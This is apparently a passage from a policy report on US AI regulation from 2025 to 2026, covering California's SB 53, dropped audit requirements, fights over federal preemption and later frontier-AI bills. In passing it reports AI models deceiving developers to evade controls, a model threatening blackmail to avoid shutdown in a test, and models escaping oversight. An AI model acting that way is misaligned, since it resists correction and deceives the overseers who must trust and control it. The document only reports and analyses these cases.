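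In both examples, companies knew about a danger and hid it, so the examples show more about what happens when companies keep secrets than about what happens when they don't understand the risks. AI developers have no equivalent of Exxon's climate model for predicting what their next model will be able to do. In the tobacco case, outsiders also found the danger without the companies' files. A 1954 study, for instance, found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. But researchers could do this only after a great many people had smoked for years, and nobody wants to learn about catastrophic AI risks by waiting for the harm to occur.

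Bommasani and colleagues also argued that governments needn't wait for harm before acting, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. The general point is right, but the example is a poor fit because physicists could make that prediction from a good theory of how the bomb worked.

The group's examples of successful regulation included seat belts and building codes. California limits the height of a step to 7.5 inches, a rule that regulates the product rather than requiring disclosure. A legislature can write such a rule once people know roughly what limit is safe. In 2025 nobody had a comparable limit for frontier models, which is a good reason to start with disclosure.

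### What companies have to tell

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, opens with the legislature's findings, none of which concerns how models work internally. The July draft had warned that a "significant information asymmetry" can develop between companies and the public. The final version instead says that public trust would benefit from more information. It also replaces "growing evidence" of possible catastrophic risks with "concern" about them. But it still criticizes developers' secrecy, in a new finding that some developers' reporting is not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public.

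The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with certain weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

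SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it decides which capabilities would be dangerous, how it checks whether a model has them and how it uses outside assessors. The developer writes the framework itself but must then comply with it, so the law indirectly mandates whatever testing the developer promises. For example, a company that promises to test whether each of its models can help with biological weapons must do so. The framework mainly reduces secrecy, though the promised tests can also reveal capabilities that nobody predicted.

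**Transparency reports.** A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It can put these in a system card like the one Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.1. Readers learn what the tests found, but may not be able to tell from a summary whether the tests were any good. According to *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, the EU requires companies to disclose more detail, but only to a government agency. Companies similarly send private summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services for models they use internally, normally every three months.

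**Incident reports.** Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company needn't report a theft that hasn't hurt anyone yet, even though the thieves could still misuse the model.

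Another reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception has to happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener gives the example of a developer catching a model lying about how well its safeguards against helping with bioweapons work. Interpretability could matter most for this part of the law, because readouts of a model's activations might reveal a lie that isn't apparent from its text. However, the law doesn't require anyone to look inside the model, and a company that examines its models more closely may find more incidents it has to report.

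SB 53 protects employees who work on the risks it covers from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety or a breach of the law. This protection is the best check on a company that hides a bad test result, but it can't help with problems the employees don't know about.

Nobody outside the company routinely verifies the published documents. Developers can redact them to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company can be wrong about its model without breaking the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

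### How the audits disappeared

The bill included an audit requirement for part of the summer. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing, staff wrote that a teacher wouldn't let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. They acknowledged that the auditing market was immature, so the committee's amendments delayed the audits until 2030. The staff thought part of government's job was to help such a market grow.

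A second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists what had changed since then. The bill no longer included audits or several other provisions that would have made companies' claims easier to check.

| | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Annual, from 2030 | None |
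| Information about outside evaluators | Their access, their independence and any limits on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement |
| Whether outsiders could reproduce the assessments | Developer must describe | No specific duty |
| A model reaching a danger threshold for the first time | Report to the Attorney General | No incident report for this alone |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Published | Confidential summaries |
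| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The staff said the legislature had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They reported no new evidence that audits wouldn't work. They also noted that outside testers and auditors had lost their whistleblower protection because they were contractors.

Adam Billen of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the September hearing that the latest amendments brought it closer to the working group's recommendations. The September analysis shows that on audits, the amendments moved the bill further from them. In a letter of support, Anthropic said that SB 53 implemented "trust but verify" through disclosure requirements. That overstates what the law does, because it helps people read companies' claims much more than it helps them verify those claims.

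### The technical claims for and against

Some of the staff's evidence of danger was weaker than it looked. The July analysis describes a class at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The staff didn't say how students with only a search engine would have done, although the working group had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk. In another example, researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons within six hours. That specialised system was presumably far below the bill's computing threshold, so the example better supports opponents who said the bill covered the wrong models.

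The staff corrected one exaggeration in September. They had written in July that a Claude 4 model blackmailed an engineer in an experiment, and they changed this to say that the model had indicated an intent to do so.

The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, and gave DeepSeek as an example. They could quote the working group, which had recommended computing thresholds only as an easy first screen, if at all, and had cautioned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. The objection still looks strong, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls below SB 53's computing threshold and would have fallen below SB 1047's.

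The associations also objected to publishing security practices in detail, which they compared to a bank putting the location of its cameras online. The legislature partly accepted this and required less detail. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, called the risk of models evading human control highly abstract and said companies might face investigation over "what a model might enable". It also objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which had been in SB 1047 but wasn't in SB 53.

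None of the opponents' letters in the two analyses claimed that researchers now understood how the models work. No one at the September hearing mentioned black boxes or interpretability, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

The hearing was mostly about innovation. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, said of where the technology was going, "We don't know what we don't know", and asked how legislators could be sure they wouldn't stifle it. Wiener answered that a disaster without any law in place could provoke a much harsher reaction, and that his bill was "very light touch". Both were guessing about the future, but Dixon's worry counted less against a bill that made fewer demands.

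Dixon also asked whether people with bad intentions would obey the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair, replied that whistleblower protection would let well-meaning employees warn the state. This protection helps against a reckless developer, but less against a criminal who uses a careful developer's model, and Dixon seemed to have both in mind. The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1.

### What a developer doesn't know

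The working group had itself written, in a passage that the July analysis quotes, that the value of transparency is "naturally limited by the information these developers have", and that developers alone can't fully understand the technology or its risks. If a company tests a model thoroughly for help with known pathogens but never thinks to test whether it can disable a water system, its transparency report can be complete and truthful and still miss that danger.

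The working group proposed bringing in outsiders. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs, and they have more varied backgrounds and no commercial ties to the developer. This works well when capabilities are unpredictable, because more testers will try more things. It does little to explain how a model works, since testers could discover what it does without finding out why.

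The July audits would not have included this kind of testing. Auditors would have checked whether the developer had followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check. A company whose protocol overlooked the water system could have passed. Removing the audits made the law worse at catching dishonest or careless companies, but probably not much worse at finding dangers that nobody had thought of.

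The law can still help with those dangers in two ways. If a company's summary is detailed enough, outside experts can read what the company tested and notice what it left out. The public can also report incidents, though usually only after something has gone wrong. But SB 53 mostly collects evidence that companies have chosen to produce. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, was therefore too optimistic in saying that it would help provide "all the evidence we need" for informed policy, a remark reported by Senator Scott Wiener.

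### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the state's first public accounts of how it is working aren't due until 2027. Incident and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law, so for most of the first year outsiders have had to judge the law mainly by what companies publish. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must produce annual summaries of the reports that don't name the companies. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and developers covered, though only the legislature can change them.

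Those documents can include much more information than SB 53 requires. For example, the law doesn't mention evaluation awareness, but Anthropic has published figures on it. These extra disclosures are voluntary, so a company can stop making them.

Anthropic no longer thinks disclosure is enough. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "it is time to go beyond transparency", in an essay that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in its July analysis of SB 813. He wanted qualified third parties to test powerful models for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government to block models that failed to meet high safety standards. His reason was that the risks were now "clearly here", not that researchers understood the models better. His plan would also need an agreed pass mark, and a year earlier the working group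 had found no basis for one.

### Who would audit the auditors?

SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would create a commission to write standards for AI auditors. The minimum standards would cover compliance with state law, and the advanced standards would be for developers who want to show that they do substantially more. Following the standards would be voluntary. The bill could take effect only if AB 1405, which would create a register of auditors, also became law.

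In the July 2026 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that California had still not enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI. Four bills, including SB 53, had contained such a requirement, but it was later removed from each. The staff again described AI systems as "black boxes" because companies keep their design and effectiveness secret. They also said that when an algorithm assesses college applicants, it is nearly impossible to work out how much the essay counted compared with the grades. Secrecy only partly explains this difficulty. An auditor with full access could change the grades and run the system again, but might still be unable to say how a large neural network combined them with the essay.

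The advanced standards would have auditors assess a system's safety, reliability, security and foreseeable risks. They wouldn't require anyone to explain the system's internal computations, so auditors could begin before interpretability improves.

The staff thought audit requirements kept failing mainly because nobody had settled who could perform audits and by what standards. They based this on a letter in which trade associations opposing AB 1405 called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". By July 2026, the Illinois legislature had nevertheless passed a bill requiring annual audits of large frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and the governor had signalled that he would sign it. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which will be difficult if the trade associations are right that comprehensive standards don't exist.

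The reaction to SB 813, a bill to create standards, suggests that missing standards were not the only obstacle in California. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, two of the associations that had complained about the lack of standards, opposed the bill. The Chamber doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every industry that uses AI, and pointed out that established standards bodies draw on thousands of experts. TechNet objected that another set of state standards would add to a patchwork of conflicting rules.

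## How were these claims used in the fight over federal preemption?

TechNet was repeating the main argument from a larger fight the year before. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws, mostly arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow companies down and help China. Opponents mostly defended the states' right to protect their residents, though some added that nobody knew what AI would be able to do by 2035. How the models work inside came up much less often. Dario Amodei and the Trump administration both said the models are poorly understood, but they took opposite sides on state laws.

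### What the House passed

The moratorium first appeared in May 2025 in H.R. 1, President Trump's tax and spending bill. It barred states and local governments from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy and general laws, such as those against fraud, that treat AI like any other technology. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

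The ban covered far more than frontier models. It would also have stopped states from enforcing special rules for the simple scoring software that landlords use to screen tenants, which anyone with the formula can understand. For many of the laws at stake, it hardly mattered whether researchers could explain a large neural network.

### What the supporters claimed to know

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, came close to discussing opacity at a hearing on 8 May. He complained that President Biden's executive order had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque" and so laid the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and certifications (transcript, Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025).

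Cruz was right that people cite the opacity of AI models to argue for audits, but he didn't deny that the models are opaque. His own reasons were economic. He blamed regulation for Europe's weak technology industry, said America had to beat China, and wanted Congress to regulate AI as lightly as it had the early internet. He also mocked the idea that AI engineers "lack the intelligence" to build AI responsibly without bureaucrats. But the engineers who build the models are among the people who say they can't explain them, so the difficulty isn't a lack of intelligence.

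Two of his precedents were weaker than he suggested. He said the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes lasted ten years, but Congress first passed it for three years and then repeatedly extended it. It also blocked certain taxes rather than safety rules. He said California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but both houses of the legislature passed it before Governor Newsom vetoed it.

Cruz asked the best-known witness, Sam Altman of OpenAI, how harmful it would be for America to require government approval before release. Altman answered that it "would be disastrous". Two years earlier, he had suggested to the Senate that the government license the most capable models. He now said he was nervous about "standards being set too early", though he was happy for a government body to adopt standards once the industry had worked them out. This version of the "too early" argument leaves the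 timing to the companies. When the Democrat Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough for now, Altman said no.

Altman's clearest remark about understanding came near the end, when Senator John Fetterman asked about the "singularity", the idea that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace. Altman said nobody yet fully understood where the technology was going, and that future tools would do things "we cannot quite wrap our heads around". He recommended humility and some caution. He was talking about future capabilities, so his remark would be just as true if every existing model were fully understood.

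In written answers after the hearing, Altman told senators that OpenAI would "continue to be transparent about how our models work", and gave as an example its published "model spec", which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The spec can help someone check a model's answers against the company's intentions, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at those answers. Taken literally, Altman's phrase considerably overstated what OpenAI knew.

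Cruz finally asked the four witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI laws, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant but liked the sound of a single light-touch federal approach. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews". He had earlier warned against preapproval requirements, so he presumably meant reviews with little or no power to stop a release.

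Altman's puzzlement was reasonable. A learning period makes sense if someone will use it to learn, but the House text didn't require AI companies to test their models or report anything while the states waited. As Casper and colleagues argued about delay in general, companies often have reasons not to collect evidence of danger unless the law makes them.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made a fuller case in September, after the moratorium had failed. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), he counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the country, including over 130 in New York and almost 50 in California. He could also quote Democratic governors. Jared Polis of Colorado had endorsed a moratorium after signing a state AI law he disliked, and the governors of Connecticut and New York had complained about a patchwork of state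 laws. Most bills never become law, so the count exaggerates the problem, but a company with customers in every state still has to follow the strictest rules or offer different versions of its product.

Thierer's other main arguments were about China and about Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. He also objected that the European approach puts the burden of proof on entrepreneurs, treating them as "guilty until proven innocent".

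His one argument about knowledge was that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal officials. He therefore wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, to oversee the safety of frontier models. The point about classified intelligence is good, particularly for weapons, but the point about expertise is weaker because a state can hire or consult experts, as California did before passing SB 53. Both points support federal oversight, but neither supports a moratorium that would have removed state laws without replacing them.

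### Ten years of uncertainty

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, had voted for H.R. 1 without noticing the moratorium. On 3 June she said she would have voted no had she known about it. She called it a violation of states' rights and said that people have "no idea what AI will be capable of" over the next ten years. Her objection mattered because the bill had passed the House by one vote.

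Her second argument is Wiener's argument from unpredictability stretched over a decade. In opposing SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz had cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models grows 4.1 times a year. If that continued for t years, training would use 4.1^t times as much as at the start:

after 5 years: 4.1^5 ≈ 1,200 times

after 10 years: 4.1^10 ≈ 1.3 million times

The growth may well slow, because nobody can multiply spending on chips and electricity indefinitely. But even the five-year figure is far beyond what researchers can forecast from present models, especially for particular capabilities.

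A supporter of the moratorium could answer that if nobody knows what AI will do in 2035, the states don't know what rules to write either. That is a fair reply to a state that wants to fix detailed requirements for ten years, but it works less well as a defense of a ten-year ban. A state that gets a rule wrong can amend it at its next session, and the other 49 can learn from the mistake. Lifting the moratorium early would have required the agreement of both houses of Congress and the president.

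Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar also argued from uncertainty. At the May hearing, she quoted the columnist David Brooks, who had found it "literally unknowable" whether AI was leading people to heaven or hell. She concluded that Congress should set some rules.

House Democrats from California put more weight on trust. In a 5 June letter to Senate leaders, they argued that guardrails help innovation because people are readier to use products they trust (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). They objected to ten years without enforcement of state laws, "especially without federal alternatives", which would affect measures such as California's rules on disclosing training data and on telling patients when AI writes to them. Both rules concern things that a company or hospital already knows. The letter's case for transparency would therefore still hold if researchers learned to explain how models work,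 but it doesn't address dangers that nobody has found yet.

### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

Republicans were passing H.R. 1 through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but limits the bill to spending and taxes. Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. A state that wanted any of the new money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

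Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed the moratorium from early on, and 17 Republican governors signed a letter against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz at the end of June. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's likenesses, as long as those laws didn't put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

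Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, saying it could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

Not all of the 99 senators who voted to remove the preemption provision opposed preemption. Cruz, for example, voted for removal once he had lost. The vote was even less a judgment on whether people understand AI, since Blackburn's stated reasons were about children, artists and political bias, where harms were already visible in 2025.

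### Amodei's two texts

In April 2025, two months before the vote, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the fullest argument from opacity that anyone in this dispute made. He wrote that many of the risks of generative AI result from opacity. Companies can't rule out harmful behaviour that they can't predict from a model's internals, and they find ways round a model's safeguards only by chance. Some lenders can't use such models to assess mortgages because the law requires them to explain their decisions.

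Amodei also argued that opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence that a model is deceptive or seeks power, and that without such evidence it is hard to win support for addressing the danger. Newsom asked for empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. On Amodei's account, some of that evidence is missing because nobody can look inside the models properly. This problem applies less to weapons, since testers can measure whether a model helps novices without knowing how it does so.

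Amodei hoped the research would produce something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, and he would "bet strongly" on having it within five to ten years. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the roughly 30 million features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most about 3% of the total.

He also expected AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Yet he didn't want the law to require AI scans, because the practice was so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He proposed three other things:

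- more interpretability research, in companies and universities;
- light rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release;
- controls on exports of chips to China, which might give America a lead of one or two years, part of which it could spend on making models interpretable.

Amodei's dates don't quite fit together. If the scan arrives between 2030 and 2035 and the powerful systems arrive by 2027, the gap is at least three years, and a two-year lead doesn't close it. He saw the danger and called the situation a race. Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 was much more ambitious than his bet, and the 2026 results on planted faults are well short of that goal.

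The second text was an op-ed by Amodei in the *New York Times* on 5 June, the same day as the California Democrats' letter. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, Amodei sympathised with the wish to avoid a patchwork of state laws and to compete with China but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He argued that without a federal plan, the moratorium would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy.

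Amodei wanted Congress and the White House to write a national transparency standard instead. Developers would have to adopt policies for testing their models, publish those policies, and say what they had done about the results. States could pass similar narrow laws in the meantime, and the federal standard could later supersede them. Amodei therefore objected only to preempting state laws without a federal standard to replace them.

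The two texts make compatible recommendations. Both recommend disclosure, and in the essay Amodei had already mentioned California as a place to try it. The moratorium would have prevented that. The op-ed goes slightly further because it would require companies to adopt and publish a testing policy, and therefore to do some testing.

In the essay, though, Amodei reasons from what nobody can see inside a model, while in the op-ed, as *The Hill* describes it, he reasons from the speed of progress and from an experiment in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. This behavioural evidence was much easier to explain to a newspaper reader than sparse features. But the essay also contained a good argument against the moratorium that he seems not to have used. If scans of AI models become reliable between 2030 and 2035, the moratorium would have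 prevented states from enforcing a law requiring them until it ended in the middle of 2035.

Amodei found the situation "basically unacceptable", so it is harder to say whether light rules were enough. Disclosure tells the public how little a company knows, but it doesn't increase the company's knowledge. Amodei had a sound reason for not requiring scans, but it didn't apply to ordinary behavioural tests, which companies already knew how to run. A year later he was asking for those tests to be required.

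### An action plan that calls models poorly understood

On 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which describes the inner workings of frontier AI systems as "poorly understood". According to the plan, technologists know in general terms how large language models work but often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the behaviour of any specific system hard to predict. Schumer had said much the same in 2023 and had wanted the law to require explanations.

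The administration's plan recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the military research agency DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also asks CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with the companies that develop them. The plan warns against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage" and proposes withholding federal AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules, though it says Washington shouldn't interfere with prudent state laws. In his speech launching the plan, Trump asked for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states", as Thierer quotes him.

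The document can hold both positions because it treats opacity mainly as an obstacle to using AI. Its passage on poor understanding says that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. If the problem is that the military can't rely on a model, the government should fund research to make models more reliable, and rules that slow the technology would work against that aim. Someone who sees opacity as a danger to the public will want a check on the companies as well as the research.

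This is not contradictory, but the plan also assumes that buyers will protect themselves. The Pentagon can test a model and refuse to buy it, but a person whose hospital or power company suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack never had that choice. Supporters of the plan could reply that existing law already punishes the attacker and that CAISI's evaluations would catch the worst dangers. However, the evaluations depended on the companies' cooperation, so they offered the least protection against a company that preferred not to know about its model's dangers.

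The plan is also an unusually clear example of the "research first" argument, and it is more honest than most because it would fund the research.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Congressional Republicans tried again in November 2025, when House leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump supported them and again asked for one federal standard instead of 50 state ones. The attempt failed in early December after members of both parties objected.

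Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. A president can't override state laws by order, so the order worked indirectly. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list onerous ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states on the list. It also directed the president's advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety and some other subjects.

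The order raised familiar objections to 50 different regulatory regimes and their cost to startups, to states regulating beyond their borders, and to laws such as Colorado's that might push developers to build "ideological bias" into models. In July the administration had called frontier models poorly understood, but in December it did not cite how well models are understood as a reason for or against state laws.

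One part of the order does bear on opacity. It required the Commerce Department to look in particular for state laws that compel companies to disclose or report information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. After the veto of SB 1047, California had settled on disclosure as the least demanding way to deal with poor understanding and secrecy. The order therefore put even light rules at some risk, though it also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard.

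In September, Hawley, a Republican who had fought the moratorium, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that went much further than disclosure. It would have required developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them.

### Did any supporter of preemption say the models are understood?

In the statements above, Cruz, Altman, Smith and Thierer don't say that researchers now understand the models, and the White House said that researchers do not understand them.

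| Who | On understanding or predicting AI | Other arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz | Objected to calling AI opaque, without disputing it | Compliance costs, Europe's example, China |
| Altman | Nobody fully understands where AI is going | One federal approach, competition with China |
| Thierer | State officials know less than federal ones | Patchwork, interstate commerce, China |
| Trump's Action Plan | Inner workings are poorly understood | Red tape, the race for AI leadership |
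| Greene | Nobody knows what AI will do in ten years | States' rights |
| California House Democrats | AI is spreading and changing quickly | Trust, consumer protection, no federal alternative |
| Amodei | Nobody can explain models in detail; ten years is too far ahead to predict | No federal plan to replace state laws |

Andreessen Horowitz was the most likely source of such a claim, because in 2023 it had told the US president and the UK Parliament that the black-box problem was solved, and its partner Casado had told the Senate the same. But the two articles from the firm that Thierer cites in 2025 are about other subjects. One is about the Constitution's commerce clause, and the other attacks Europe's precautionary approach. These are a few prominent statements from a long lobbying campaign, so someone may still have made the claim in a meeting or a letter.

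But supporters of preemption didn't need to claim that scientists understood AI, because the patchwork argument works equally well for cars, cosmetics or anything else that companies sell across state lines. The claim could also have hurt them, since Cruz would then have had trouble explaining why the ten-year learning period was needed.

### Preemption in exchange for testing

By the middle of 2026, supporters of preemption were offering federal oversight in return. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws for three years, down from ten, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI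 Act* (2026), the preemption could reach three state laws on frontier developers. The draft would also have written CAISI into law, with a director to oversee evaluations of American and foreign AI systems.

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her to support the bill. Anthropic had learned of these capabilities by testing the model, and a member of Congress could find the results alarming without an explanation of Mythos's internal computations. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*, Obernolte mentioned innovation, American leadership and protection from "emerging risks".

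In March, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Mike Lawler had introduced a separate bill on secrecy, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. They complained in *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the public generally can't find out what data companies use or how they train and test their models.

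AI companies offered their own plans in June, including a federal framework from OpenAI that combined preemption with testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI specified preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds or institutions needed to assess the models, most of which don't exist yet. This objection uses the immaturity argument against an AI company. If Congress passed such a plan, state laws could be preempted immediately, while the federal tests meant to replace them could take years of scientific work to develop.

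Anthropic's plan came eight days later, with the essay in which Amodei asked for rules that go beyond transparency. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted Trump's recent AI order, which relied on voluntary reviews, to make testing mandatory. His position on preemption had shifted a little since the op-ed. In 2025, a federal disclosure standard would have been enough to replace state rules. Now, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic wanted state rules to stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal.

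In October, *Politico* obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The bill would preempt some state laws. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developer could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

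The draft's requirement that a danger be "imminent" could be hard to meet. Suppose evaluators find that a model can probably help a novice make a pathogen, but nobody knows whether any novice is trying. A court might not call that danger imminent, even though it is foreseeable. In effect, the draft requires the government to prove the danger, which is harder when the model is poorly understood. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the framework that the company had advocated since June.

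### The bills of autumn 2026

Obernolte and Trahan had by then turned the part of their draft about frontier models into a bill. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, they introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Progress after that was slow, and in mid-September Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

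Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to a Reuters story cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to preserve the states' powers and make independent audits mandatory. The coalition wrote that people outside the companies, including members of Congress, lack "meaningful insight into what these models can do" and can't tell whether companies keep their own commitments (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026).

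That sentence combines unpredictability with secrecy, and it overstates both. Anyone can read the long reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, which include unflattering results. But the groups were right that such reports are largely voluntary and that outsiders have trouble checking them. The groups also cited the summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight. None of these arguments depended on whether anyone could trace a model's computations.

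By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier models: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Jacobs, Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, which the comparison calls a remarkable shift.

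| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability and possible limits on the speed of development |

In May 2025, Altman called prior approval disastrous, and Schatz assured Cruz that not even the committee's Democrats were proposing European-style prior approval. Nineteen months later, a Democratic senator was proposing a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think his bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. The administration had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

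Hashim and colleagues describe duties on testing, licensing, liability and human oversight, but mention none to explain a model's computations or examine its activations. Leaving these out is probably sensible while the available tools miss so many planted faults. Government evaluators working inside a company would still be well placed to ask for its internal readouts, and the SAFE AI Act's standards might one day require them.

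The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to model development. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, which a developer may discover only after training. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, possibly well before the government's evaluators had tested anything.

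## How do legislators weigh conflicting technical claims?

Few legislators can check a claim about a neural network themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. Researchers have rarely studied how they decide, and none seem to have run an experiment on what legislators do when experts disagree about how well people understand AI models. Existing studies suggest that legislators pay about as much attention to stories as to expert information, and that companies have far more access to legislators than anyone else does. Committee staff and other official checkers catch errors, but they are better placed to spot mistakes about a bill than about the science.

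### Stories and expert information

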